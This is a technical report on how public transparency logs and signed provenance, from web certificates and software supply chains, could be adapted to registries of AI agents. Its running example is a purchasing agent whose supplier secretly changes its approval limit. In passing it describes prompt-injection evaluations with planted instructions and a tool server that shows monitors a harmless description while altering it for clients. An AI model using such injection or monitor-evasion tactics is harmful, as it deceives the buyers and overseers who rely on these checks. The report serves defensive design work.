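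Under these rules, Chrome would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate if it was unlogged, and Google could have found it within a day if it was logged. But the owner of a domain or address still has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina CA issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that Cloudflare uses.

### What each party must be trusted to do

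| Party | What others trust it to do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Check that the applicant controls the domain | A false certificate appears in the public logs |
| Log operators | Publish the certificates they have signed timestamps for, and show every reader the same log | A missing entry contradicts a signed timestamp, and browser makers can drop the log |
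| Browser makers | Choose reliable authorities and logs, and reject unlogged certificates | Users accept certificates that the domain's owner cannot see |
| Monitors | Read every log and report the relevant entries | A false certificate is public but nobody notices it |
| Domain owner | Know which certificates it requested, and act on any others | A false certificate stays in use |

An authority can hide a certificate only with help. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that an authority and two log operators could in theory produce an unpublished certificate with valid timestamps. An authority that also runs a log, as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt do, would need only one other log operator. A government might also compel several companies in the same country to cooperate.

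Chrome used to guard against this by requiring at least one timestamp from a log run by Google. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) says Google adopted that rule because there were few log operators at first. In March 2021, Google began auditing the timestamps Chrome receives to check that the logs have published the certificates. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that timestamps from two different operators would be enough from April 2022. A log could still present a split view, with different contents for different readers, unless outside witnesses compare and countersign its checkpoints.

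Google has a lot of power in this system. Its engineers test whether each log is available 99 per cent of the time, gives valid proofs and keeps its contents consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets the Chrome team remove a log at any time and for any reason. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reserves the right to assess logs itself, but its *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson) directs log operators to apply through Google's programme.

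### Cheaper logs and a one-minute limit

The original logs became expensive to run as the web grew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, when Laurie and colleagues published the standard for these logs, RFC 6962. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly seven figures.

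Most of the cost came from databases. In the original design, a log's servers look up or calculate an answer to each request, and every certificate needs a different proof. Let's Encrypt split its logs into separate databases by certificate expiry date, but each database still grew to between 7 and 10 terabytes. Readers who tried to download an entire log could overload it. When operators limited the number of requests, monitors took longer to find false certificates. Several important logs also missed their deadlines for publishing certificates, and browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses them.

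In 2023 the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed serving a log as ordinary files, called tiles. Each full tile contains 256 hashes or certificates and never changes, so log operators can keep it on cheap storage services and store copies close to readers. Monitors download the tiles and assemble the proofs themselves. The Merkle tree and its guarantees stay the same.

Let's Encrypt's version also removes the delay before publication. The log holds each submission briefly, adds a batch of certificates to the tree and only then returns the timestamps. Other tiled logs may publish slightly later, but Google limits the delay to one minute. DeBlasio (2025) justified the limit in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* by the need to detect certificates quickly. A false certificate could stay out of view for a day under the old convention, but should now be visible almost immediately.

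In *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, Ristić (2025) reported Valsorda's figure of about $10,000 a year for Tuscolo, the first log of this kind. That is roughly a hundredth of the Let's Encrypt bill, although that bill covers several logs. The lower cost has attracted at least one small independent operator, IPng Networks, but as of September 2025, five organisations still ran the logs that recorded most of the world's certificates.

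Google began accepting applications for tiled logs in April 2025, but at first Chrome required one timestamp from an older log in case the new software failed. By November three operators had tiled logs that Chrome recognised, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that condition, which no longer appears in Google's policy. Let's Encrypt made its older logs read-only in December 2025 and scheduled them to close on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs only tiled logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

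### Making logging part of issuing a certificate

Until June 2026, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules for authorities. Chrome would reject the certificate, but other software might accept it. Since 15 June, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to record every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before they issue the certificate. An authority that breaks the rule risks losing Chrome's trust altogether. Google recommends but does not require logging final certificates within 24 hours, although DigiCert (2026) told its customers that the requirement covers final certificates too.

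Some DigiCert customers had kept certificates out of the logs to avoid revealing unannounced brands or details of their internal networks through domain names. Because of the new rule, DigiCert removed this option on 1 June and advised these customers to use private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

Browser makers and authorities now plan to merge the certificate with the log, because quantum computers could forge today's signatures and the signatures that resist them are much larger. Let's Encrypt (2026) estimates that simply substituting the larger signatures would push the data needed to open one secure connection well past 10 kilobytes. In a Merkle tree certificate, the authority signs the top hash of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and each website presents an inclusion proof. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe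 HTTPS* (2026), an authority cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree.

Google and Cloudflare are testing Merkle tree certificates on real traffic, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each connection. Google plans to invite established log operators to start issuing public Merkle tree certificates in the first quarter of 2027 and to open the programme to other authorities in the third quarter. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has applied to four programmes that decide which certificate authorities to trust. In December 2026, Cloudflare moved its deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI (Cloudflare, 2026). Apple has also committed to the format. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum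 PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple will require three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days.

An agent registry, a directory of declared configurations and evaluations, could copy this idea by issuing each declaration only as an inclusion proof from a public log. A supplier then could not give a buyer a declaration missing from the log.

### Would public logs work as well for agents?

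Ristić calls Certificate Transparency "a resounding success", and the logs have made it much harder to use a false certificate in secret. That success depends on four conditions: certificate authorities log a simple object, browsers refuse certificates that are not logged, domain owners can recognise a wrong entry, and several independent organisations run the logs. AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than others.

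A certificate is simple because it ties a name to a key in a standard format. A declared configuration covers many settings, and operators have no common format for it. An evaluation score means little unless the reader knows which version of the agent took which tests. Standards could fix much of this, and a log could store a hash of a long document instead of the document itself.

The more serious difference is that a website has to present a certificate to open a secure connection in Chrome, so the certificate in the log is the one the site uses. The purchasing agent can run without its declaration, so a public log would have kept giving valid proofs for the February declaration after the change of 3 March.

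Publishing the declaration also helps attackers avoid review. An attacker who reads that a person reviews every order above $500 will place orders for $499. The supplier could log only a hash of the declaration combined with a secret random value, so that nobody could guess the limit by hashing likely amounts. But monitors would then learn only that the declaration had changed, and would have to ask the supplier how.

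A buyer's ordering software could easily do what the browser does and refuse to deal with an agent unless the agent's declaration came with proof of logging. But one buyer has little influence. Chrome could impose its rule on every certificate authority because so many people used it. No one has comparable influence over agents yet, although a large marketplace or a regulator might gain it.

Software that rejects unlogged certificates also needs constant maintenance. Google sends Chrome a new list of approved logs every day, and Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule if its latest list is more than 70 days old. Otherwise, an outdated browser might reject good certificates from newer logs. Other apps that enforce the rule have the same problem. In its *Certificate Transparency* guidance for developers, Google announced deliberate interruptions of up to four hours each, between July and November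 2026, for apps that had not adapted to its changes. Buyers' software would need a similarly current list of the logs it accepts for agents, which somebody would have to maintain.

Expiry dates would make refusal more useful. If a declaration has no end date, the supplier can raise the limit and say nothing. If each declaration lasted seven days, one from February would have expired before the buyer looked on 10 March. The supplier would have had to log the new limit, stop dealing with that buyer, or sign a new statement that the limit was still $500. If the real setting later came to light, that signed statement would prove that the supplier had lied, not just failed to log a change. The maximum lifetime of ordinary web certificates is also being shortened, for other reasons, and will fall to 47 days by March 2029.

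The analogy is weakest in recognising a wrong entry. Google knows which certificates it has requested. If one appears that it did not request, the mistake or fraud is someone else's, and Google has good reason to report it. With the purchasing agent, the supplier is best placed to know the real approval limit, but it is also the party the buyer suspects. The supplier would recognise a false $500 entry but have no reason to report it. A monitor could read the whole log but would have nothing to compare the $500 with.

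Public logs would still help against impersonation, because the supplier could spot an agent that an outsider had registered in its name, just as a domain owner can spot a false certificate. The supplier could also spot an unauthorised configuration published by an employee, provided that someone else at the company was watching the log.

Other people can check an entry if they independently know some of the relevant facts. If an outside laboratory found that 30 of the 200 planted instructions succeeded, it would notice a public entry that put the number at 3. A tool vendor could notice an incorrect description of its tool. A buyer knows which orders it received, but usually not whether a person at the supplier approved them. So a public log will probably protect outside testers' evaluation results better than it protects approval limits, which nobody outside the supplier can normally see.

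Independent logs are the easiest of the four conditions to reproduce. An operator changes its agent's settings far less often than authorities issue certificates, so a log for agents should cost less than one for the web. Agent operators could be required to use two logs, which would make it harder for a supplier to collude with a log operator to create a false history. But Google's early difficulty in finding enough log operators suggests that low costs may not be enough. Most of the main certificate logs belong to companies that issue certificates or make browsers, which need the web to be secure. A log for agents would need backers with a similar interest, and they should not be the operators whose declarations it holds.

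A log for agents would also have to keep its entries for longer than certificate logs do. Each certificate log covers a fixed range of expiry dates, and its operator eventually switches it off because browsers no longer accept the certificates in it. After DigiCert announced one such shutdown in May 2026, Valsorda asked it to copy some of the logs to a volunteer archive first (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert*). Some operators have switched logs off before Chrome formally retired them, and a participant in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that poor coordination could eventually leave monitors unable to see certificates that browsers still trust. A buyer who wants to know how an agent scored two years ago would consult the log mainly for its old entries, so its operators would have to commit to keeping them long after the declarations had expired.

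## Agent registries that use public logs

Three published designs adapt certificate logs to AI agents. Agent Name Service, the most developed, ties each agent to a domain name and logs every version its operator registers. The AGTP Transparency Log gives each agent a permanent origin record. The Agent Record keeps a separate log for each agent and has outside witnesses countersign it. All three make it hard to change an agent's identity unnoticed, but none of their log formats requires an approval limit or an evaluation score. A buyer who looked up an agent could therefore find valid proofs but no record of its approval limit or evaluation results.

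All three have appeared as individual Internet-Drafts, and none is a standard.

### Names and certificates in Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026) opens with a payment agent about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor could register a similar domain name and get a valid certificate. A genuine supplier could also pass a security audit and then change its model without telling anyone, and its certificate would still be valid. The paper's five authors come from the domain seller GoDaddy, the security non-profit OWASP, Cisco and DistributedApps.ai.

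Under their design, the purchasing agent might have this name:

```
ans://v1.4.0.purchasing.supplier.example
```

The domain stays the same for the life of the agent, and the version number changes. The supplier applies to a registration authority to register the name. The authority's role is much like that of a certificate authority for websites.

1. The supplier submits the domain, the version, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate.
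2. The authority asks the supplier to place a chosen value on its website or in its records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The authority obtains the agent's certificates.
4. It signs a registration event and submits it to a transparency log. Nobody can undo this step.
5. The supplier installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

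The agent has two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and it can stay the same when the version changes. The identity certificate contains the full name, including the version, so each new version needs a new certificate. Industry rules bar public certificate authorities from issuing certificates with such names, so a private authority issues them, and the buyer's software has to be set up to trust that authority.

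The buyer sees the identity certificate only when the agent opens the connection. If the buyer connects to the agent, the buyer receives the server certificate and has to look up the version in DNS or the log. The lookup can be ambiguous after an upgrade, because both versions stay active until the supplier revokes the old one. Both log entries may contain the same server certificate hash, in which case the buyer cannot use the hash to tell which version answered.

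Basic registration also does little to stop the impostor with the similar domain name, who controls that domain and can therefore register an agent under it. In Courtney and colleagues' design, operators can add stronger evidence, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a code that identifies a company worldwide), but they don't have to.

### What enters the log

The registration authority logs an event when an agent version becomes active, when the operator renews it, and when it is deprecated, revoked or expired. It does not log abandoned applications. An operator that wants to return to older software has to register it under a new version number, so the log still shows the order of releases.

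Each registration entry contains the agent's name, version, certificate hashes and DNS records, as well as the method of the domain check and the relevant dates. It also identifies the server that processed the application, so that auditors can find every registration a compromised server handled.

The entry does not list what the agent can do. The operator may submit a separate description, and the authority then logs its hash. The operator may also publish a version of this description, called a Trust Card, on its own site. In the draft's worked example, the operator submits a description, but the sample log entry doesn't contain its hash. An engineer who copied the example would therefore leave the description unprotected.

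A buyer would learn little about spending from even a complete Trust Card, because it lists the functions an agent offers to others, such as looking up an order, and not the tools the agent uses. The card can also link to outside reports, with the issuer, dates and hash of each. The draft's example is a SOC 2 report, an auditor's assessment of a company's security controls. A laboratory's safety evaluation could fit the same format, but Courtney and colleagues leave standard types of claim to future work.

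The rules require a new version for every change to an agent's software or capabilities, and they list a configuration change as a reason to register one. On that reading, the supplier broke the rules on 3 March. But the supplier has to start each registration itself, and the authority never inspects the running agent, so the log proves only which version the supplier declared and when. The project provides software that registers a new version with one command, which should help with operators who skip registration because it is tedious.

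Courtney and colleagues leave other companies to judge agents' conduct. Those companies could score each agent by combining the log with audit reports, payment records and disputes.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold checks

The draft describes three levels of checking, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the buyer's software checks | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would | A trusted authority issued a certificate for this domain |
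| Silver | A hash of that certificate in the domain's signed DNS records | The domain's owner also vouches for this certificate |
| Gold | The agent's registration in the transparency log | The registration authority logged this version, and the entry is intact |

The false Google certificate from DigiNotar would have passed a Bronze check in 2011. A Silver check would have stopped it if Google had published a signed hash of its real certificate. But Silver works only for domains with signed DNS records, and the software falls back to Bronze for the rest. If the log is unreachable, a buyer attempting Gold falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. A buyer that accepts the downgrade automatically gives an attacker a reason to block its access to the log.

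The levels describe the check a buyer ran, so two buyers can reach different levels for the same agent. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* uses the same three names for how thoroughly someone verified the agent's owner. "Gold" in an advertisement for an agent could have either meaning, and neither is about the agent's safety.

### The integrity monitor

Between registrations, a service called the Agent Integrity Monitor compares what the operator publishes with the log. It checks that the agent's DNS records still exist and carry valid signatures. It also hashes the Trust Card and each function's technical description, and compares the card's hash with the one in the log and each description's hash with the one in the card. The monitor records a mismatch if a page's contents differ, but if the page fails to load, it marks the page as unreachable and tries again later.

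A monitor can publish a signed finding but cannot delist an agent, because a rival might otherwise run a false monitor to get the agent removed. The registration authority must wait until several monitors report the same problem, and must then check the evidence itself. If it agrees, it logs a suppression event, and directories that follow the log stop listing the agent. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation.

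These checks all compare published documents with logged hashes. A tool server like productivity-suite, which changed its descriptions only after a client's third call, might send the monitor the harmless version every time. The monitor also has no access to the purchasing agent's settings.

### From expired draft to Linux Foundation project

The April draft expired on 15 October 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, had announced in June that it intended to take on Agent Name Service, and on 10 November it launched the service as a project with a technical steering committee and a specification in seven documents.

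The Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes those documents as drafts under active development. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French outlet ActuIA, lists them as version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. It also reports several changes from the April design. The identity certificate and the DNS record for Silver checks are now optional, and support for Legal Entity Identifiers is postponed. Operators can never reuse a version number. A buyer can verify an agent offline, using a signed receipt and a short-lived proof of its status, but may then not learn of a revocation for up to 2 hours and 10 minutes.

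If this summary is right, making the identity certificate optional leaves the buyer worse off, because in the April design that certificate tied a connection to a version.

The log contains less than the June announcement described. According to CIO Dive, users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its operational history and code had changed. But the April log entry has no field for permissions, and a version number cannot show that code is unchanged. The description on the project's home page is more modest: "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

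Agent Name Service (ANS) is already in use, though apparently on a small scale. GoDaddy runs a public registry where operators can register their agents and people can search for them. The Linux Foundation also points to a search tool called ANS Finder and to AGNTCY, another of its projects, whose agent directory can verify ANS identities.

Eleven organisations support the project. 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026) names nine of them, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Radix. Several sell domain names, certificates or DNS services, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the question of what the domain industry stands to gain. These companies have a good reason to keep a log running, but the operators are their customers, and they profit from registrations whether or not the declarations are true.

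One company may also run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards fail if the two collude. They propose copying the log's top hash to a public ledger that neither controls, and eventually letting operators use an authority and a log from different companies.

### The AGTP Transparency Log

The buyer of a lapsed domain could inherit an agent's reputation unless the registry detects the change of ownership. Agent Name Service therefore repeats its domain check at each renewal and new version. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026), Chris Hood of Nomotic avoids the problem by deriving an agent's identifier from its origin record. AGTP is a protocol for agent communication described in companion drafts.

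A company's platform signs a permanent origin record, called the Agent Genesis, when it activates an agent. The 256-bit hash of that record is the agent's identifier, and the agent includes this identifier in every AGTP request. Anyone who receives the record can hash it and compare the result with the identifier, so nobody can substitute another record without also changing the identifier.

The platform logs an event when it issues or revokes an origin record, and when it suspends, reinstates or deprecates an agent. None of these five event types covers a new version, another tool or a higher approval limit, though Hood allows for further types. The companion AGTP draft defines the origin record's contents. If an origin record included the purchasing agent's limit, the supplier could not edit it, because a platform never reissues a record. After 3 March the supplier would have to create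 a new agent with a new identifier, or leave the old limit in the record.

The platform issues a receipt for each statement it logs, in a format borrowed from software supply chains. The receipt contains the statement's hash, its position in the log and an inclusion proof, but not the statement itself, so it is small enough to be sent with the agent's identity record. A buyer who already trusts a checkpoint can verify the receipt while the log is offline.

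The logging step is circular in revision 02 of the draft, from May 2026. To log an origin record, the platform must supply the agent's identifier, which is the hash of the finished record. But the finished record must contain the receipt, and the platform gets the receipt only after logging. Leaving the receipt out of the hashed text would solve this.

Only the platform that issued the origin record may add statements about the agent. Hood correctly argues that this prevents an agent from forging or omitting its own history. The restriction is useful against a misbehaving agent, but it helps the buyer much less if the supplier runs the platform. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could invent agents, backdate statements or show different logs to different readers, and leaves the rules for outside witnesses to a later revision. Revision 02 was set to expire on 27 November 2026.

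### The Agent Record

*The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) describes a working registry with more than 600 AI agents. Witnesses are central to the draft, which expires in February 2027 and names its author only as "Maintainer".

Each agent has its own log and signing key. The registry must record who holds the key, for example the agent or the platform that hosts it, because a signature shows only that the key's holder agreed. Every five minutes the registry signs a checkpoint. Witnesses check that the log has only grown since the last checkpoint they saw, countersign the new one, and publish their signatures where the registry cannot change them. The registry should also give a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. If the entry never appears in the log, the agent can publish the receipt as evidence.

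Agents use the log to protect their memory, the files they carry from one session to the next. An agent records a hash of its memory, called a seal, and checks the files against the seal when it next starts. A supplier could seal a settings file in the same way. The 1F916 Protocol Project warns that a seal shows only that the content is unchanged, not that it was true.

Agents can also register signed claims about one another, with supporting evidence, and others can dispute a claim without erasing it. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to providing a place for evaluation results. A laboratory with an identity in the registry could record that 30 of the 200 planted instructions succeeded, and the supplier could not remove the claim. Until the August revision, the format prevented two parties from registering the same claim about the same agent, so a second laboratory could not have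 confirmed the first one's result.

A buyer who checks an agent's exported record gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs are valid, and a witness the buyer chose has confirmed that the log only grew |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | All proofs are valid under a registry key the buyer already had, but no such witness has confirmed the log |
| Unanchored | All proofs are valid, but every key came from the record itself |
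| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, or a witness has refused or contradicted the checkpoint |

The third verdict exists because the project's own software made this mistake. Within a day of each other, two outside reviewers each found a case where the software verified a signature with a key taken from the record it was checking. A forger could have passed that check by inventing a record, signing it with a new key and enclosing the key. The project later found that an arithmetic error would also make its software accept forged proofs for logs of more than 2^32 entries, about 4.3 billion. The Merkle tree itself was sound in both cases. As of August, no independent team had rebuilt the verifier from the specification, which is the project's own test of whether the specification is complete.

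### Which facts each design logs

| Fact | Agent Name Service (April 2026 draft) | AGTP Transparency Log | Agent Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required: domain and certificate hashes. Optional: company identifier | Required: the full origin record and its hash | Required: name, key and who holds the key |
| Version | Required | No event for a new version | No set field, but the operator can seal a hash |
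| Tool list | Optional and hash only, for functions offered to others | No event for a change | Hash only, if the operator seals a list |
| Permission scope | No set field | No event for a change | Hash only, if the operator seals a file |
| Approval rules | No set field | No event for a change | Hash only, if the operator seals a file |
| Evaluation results | Optional link in the Trust Card, with at most the card's hash in the log | No set event | Optional signed claim by another party, with its hash in the log |

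A registry can test most of the required facts itself. A registration authority can confirm in a couple of minutes that an applicant controls a domain or holds a key. It has no comparable test for an approval limit, which is probably why the designers left such settings to the operator.

Where a design logs only a hash, the buyer still depends on the supplier to hand over the settings file.

### An illustrative entry for the purchasing agent

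The missing fields would be easy to add. The entry below is an illustration, not part of any of the three designs. It uses the name and identity certificate from Agent Name Service and combines the declaration and the evaluation for brevity.

```
agent            purchasing.supplier.example
version          1.4.0, replacing 1.3.2
valid            10 February to 12 March
certificate      hash of the agent's identity certificate
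settings         hash of the complete settings file
approval limit   500 US dollars per order
evaluation       200 planted instructions, 3 succeeded
  tested         hash of the settings file used in the test
  tester         name and signature of whoever ran the test
  report         hash of the full report
signed           by the supplier
```

The buyer can compare the two settings hashes to see whether the tester examined the agent in the configuration the supplier now declares. A supplier that wants to hide the limit from attackers could log only a hash of the limit combined with a secret value, and give its customers the limit and the secret value.

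Suppose the buyer accepts limits up to $1,000 and an attack success rate of up to 2 per cent. On 10 March the agent connects to the buyer's system and asks to order on its account.

1. The agent presents its identity certificate, which names version 1.4.0, and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The buyer's software asks the log for that version's entry, an inclusion proof and the latest checkpoint.
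3. It verifies the signatures of the supplier, the tester and the log, using keys it obtained earlier from another source.
4. It hashes the entry and works up the tree to the root in the checkpoint.
5. It compares the hash of the certificate it received with the one in the entry.
6. It checks the dates and asks the log whether the supplier has revoked this version or registered a newer one. (Proving that this answer is complete takes a further mechanism.)
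7. It compares the limit of $500 and the success rate of 1.5 per cent with the buyer's own rules, and accepts the agent.

Every step succeeds, even though the supplier changed the real limit to $50,000 a week ago. It did this through a setting on its own server, which did not affect the certificate, the key or the log entry. The settings hash does not help, because the buyer cannot hash the live settings. The buyer would need proof of what the server was running.

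The buyer's result depends on what the supplier chose to do on 3 March:

| What the supplier did | What the buyer finds on 10 March |
|---|---|
| Registered version 1.5.0 with a limit of $50,000 | The new limit, and an evaluation of different settings |
| Registered version 1.5.0 but kept presenting the certificate for 1.4.0 | The $500 limit, and a newer version to ask about |
| Published the new limit on its Trust Card without registering a version | A mismatch between the card and its logged hash, if the supplier had logged one |
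| Changed only the running agent | The $500 limit, with a valid proof |

The monitor may issue a public warning about a supplier that publishes its new limit but forgets to register it. If the supplier tells nobody about the new limit, it passes every check until at least 12 March. The entry expires that day, and the supplier has to sign a new one to keep this buyer.

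## The case for signed proof of origin: lessons from software supply chains

In the example registry entry for the purchasing agent, the supplier signs almost everything, including facts that others know better. The testers know how the agent scored, the model's developer knows which model it released, and each tool vendor knows what its tool does. Software engineers handle a similar problem by having each party sign a statement about its own work and attaching that statement to the file it describes.

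Software users need signed proof of origin because a typical program contains packages written by many strangers. An author's signature on a package shows who released it, but not which source code went into it or which machine built it. Engineers call a record of that history provenance. If the party that built the package signs this record, a user can check before installing the package that it came from the expected source through the expected process. The same method works for any digital file, or artefact, including an AI model or a system prompt.

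### What a signed statement contains

The open-source project in-toto publishes a common format for these statements. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has three main parts:

- The subject identifies one or more artefacts by their hashes.
- The predicate type is a web address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan.
- The predicate is the content of the claim.

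An outer envelope carries the signature. Software matches a statement to an artefact by hash alone, and the artefact's name is optional, so renaming a file cannot give it another file's good test result. A statement can list hashes of the same artefact from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. An attacker would target the weakest function listed, which is a good reason for in-toto's rule that both sides must agree on the functions they accept.

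### How much a build record proves

A build record is only as reliable as the machine that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open standard, grades builds accordingly. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Build level | What the software's producer must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provide a record of how it built the package | Honest mistakes, since anyone can forge the record |
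| 2 | Use a hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Use a hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

At Level 2, users still have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they mainly have to trust the platform.

SLSA's *Source* sets out a separate scale for source code. The lowest level requires a version control system. Higher levels require a reliable history of changes, then continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, and finally approval of every change by two trusted people. If an organisation switches off a rule and later restores it, it can't claim continuous enforcement from the original date. Under a similar requirement for agents, a supplier that lifted the $500 limit for a week in March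 couldn't later claim that it had applied continuously since February.

### Sigstore and the Rekor log

Signing creates a practical problem, because developers lose their private keys and thieves steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, uses keys that last only minutes:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account. An automated build instead gets an identity token from the platform it runs on.
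2. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the account or build process for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the artefact or statement and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature.

A user who checks the signature has to specify whose identity to expect, since anyone with an account can produce a valid signature. The user's software also checks that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

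If an intruder signs something in a developer's name, the signature appears in the transparency log Rekor, where the developer can find it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that looks for unexpected uses of an identity. The security firm warns that a log entry isn't trustworthy by default, because someone using a stolen identity can add entries too.

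Finding those entries has been difficult in practice. NVIDIA wanted to watch Rekor for signatures that others had made under its AICR software's release identity. Version 1 of the log offered no suitable search, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the log grew about 50 times faster than the scan could read it. Version 2 uses tiles, like the newer certificate logs, and a single process can keep up.

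Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that version 2 was ready for general use, with a public log valid from October 2025, and that users would move to it automatically. Sigstore has since dropped that plan and is keeping version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", though version 2 runs in production for those who choose it, as NVIDIA has. Sigstore's maintainers expect the move to quantum-resistant signatures to force changes in users' software anyway, and would prefer to disrupt users once. Most of Sigstore has relied on a single signature algorithm. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the firm made the choice of algorithm configurable and wrote implementations of two quantum-resistant algorithms.

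The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, extended this kind of signing to AI models with a tool that reached version 1.0 in April 2025. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. NVIDIA began signing the models in its public catalogue this way in 2025. Users can then confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but the signature is not evidence of how the model behaves.

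### A standard for registering any statement

Rekor mainly serves software signing. The Internet Engineering Task Force has approved a more general design, called SCITT, as a Proposed Standard, the first stage of its standards track. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a process with three main elements:

1. An issuer, such as a testing laboratory, makes a signed statement about an artefact. If the content is confidential, the statement can contain only its hash.
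2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the conditions a statement must meet before the service will log it.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, like those the AGTP log issues.

The service must also log the registration policy, so auditors can see which conditions applied when it accepted a statement. An agent registry could use such a policy to reject any evaluation that lacked the tester's signature or a hash of the approval rules. Several issuers can register conflicting statements about the same artefact, and the reader decides which issuers to trust. A second laboratory could dispute the first laboratory's score without anyone's permission. The AGTP log would not allow this, because Hood restricts it to the platform's own statements.

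Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements or leave some of their statements unregistered, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The standard says that an issuer that learns of a change in an artefact's quality "should" register a new statement, but does not require it, so the supplier that kept quiet on 3 March would not have broken a rule.

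### When every client checks: the Go checksum database

All these checks depend on someone running them. Users of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, have to run a separate command to verify provenance, but the designers of the programming language Go made checking automatic.

A Go project keeps a file of the hashes of the packages it uses (Go calls them modules), so a later download that differs will fail. The file doesn't protect the first download, because the project has no earlier hash to compare it with. Go's checksum database protects that download with a public transparency log that holds a hash for each version of each public module. When a project first needs a module, the Go software downloads and hashes it, fetches the matching log entry and checks the proofs. If the hashes differ, it refuses to continue. This has been the default since 2019, although users can turn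 it off, for example for private code.

As a result, even a module's author can't give different users different code under the same version number, or replace the code later, without causing errors. To change the code, the author has to publish a new version, which everyone can see. A service called GopherWatch alerts subscribers to new versions, so authors can find out if an intruder has published one. But if a version was malicious from the start, every user receives the same malicious code and every check succeeds.

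A buyer's software could handle agents in much the same way. The first time it used version 1.4.0 of the purchasing agent, it could fetch the settings hash from a public log and refuse any settings file that didn't match. The supplier could then no longer show the buyer a $500 limit and its insurer a $50,000 limit under the same version number.

However, one part of Go's method does not carry over, because the buyer still can't hash the agent's live settings the way the Go software hashes the code that the user is about to run.

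### An evaluation statement for the purchasing agent

The in-toto format can hold an evaluation as easily as a build record. It is safer to make the statement's only subject a manifest containing the hashes of the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the approval policy than to list the four as separate subjects. In-toto applies a statement to each subject separately, so with four subjects the supplier could present the same result for an agent that had the tested model and a different approval policy. The statement below is an illustration, and the laboratory and test are invented.

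```
statement type      in-toto statement, version 1
subject             purchasing agent 1.4.0
                    SHA-256 hash of the manifest
predicate type      agent safety evaluation
predicate
  manifest
    model             hash of the list of model files
    system prompt     hash of the full text
    tool definitions  hash of names, descriptions and inputs
    approval policy   hash of the rules, including the $500 limit
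  evaluator           Example Testing Laboratory
  test                planted instructions, version 2.3
  date                6 February
  result              200 attempts, 3 succeeded
  report              hash of the full report
signed              by Example Testing Laboratory
```

The laboratory should hash the tool definitions as the model received them, because of servers like productivity-suite. It should also name the exact version of the test, since scores from a version with easier planted instructions aren't comparable.

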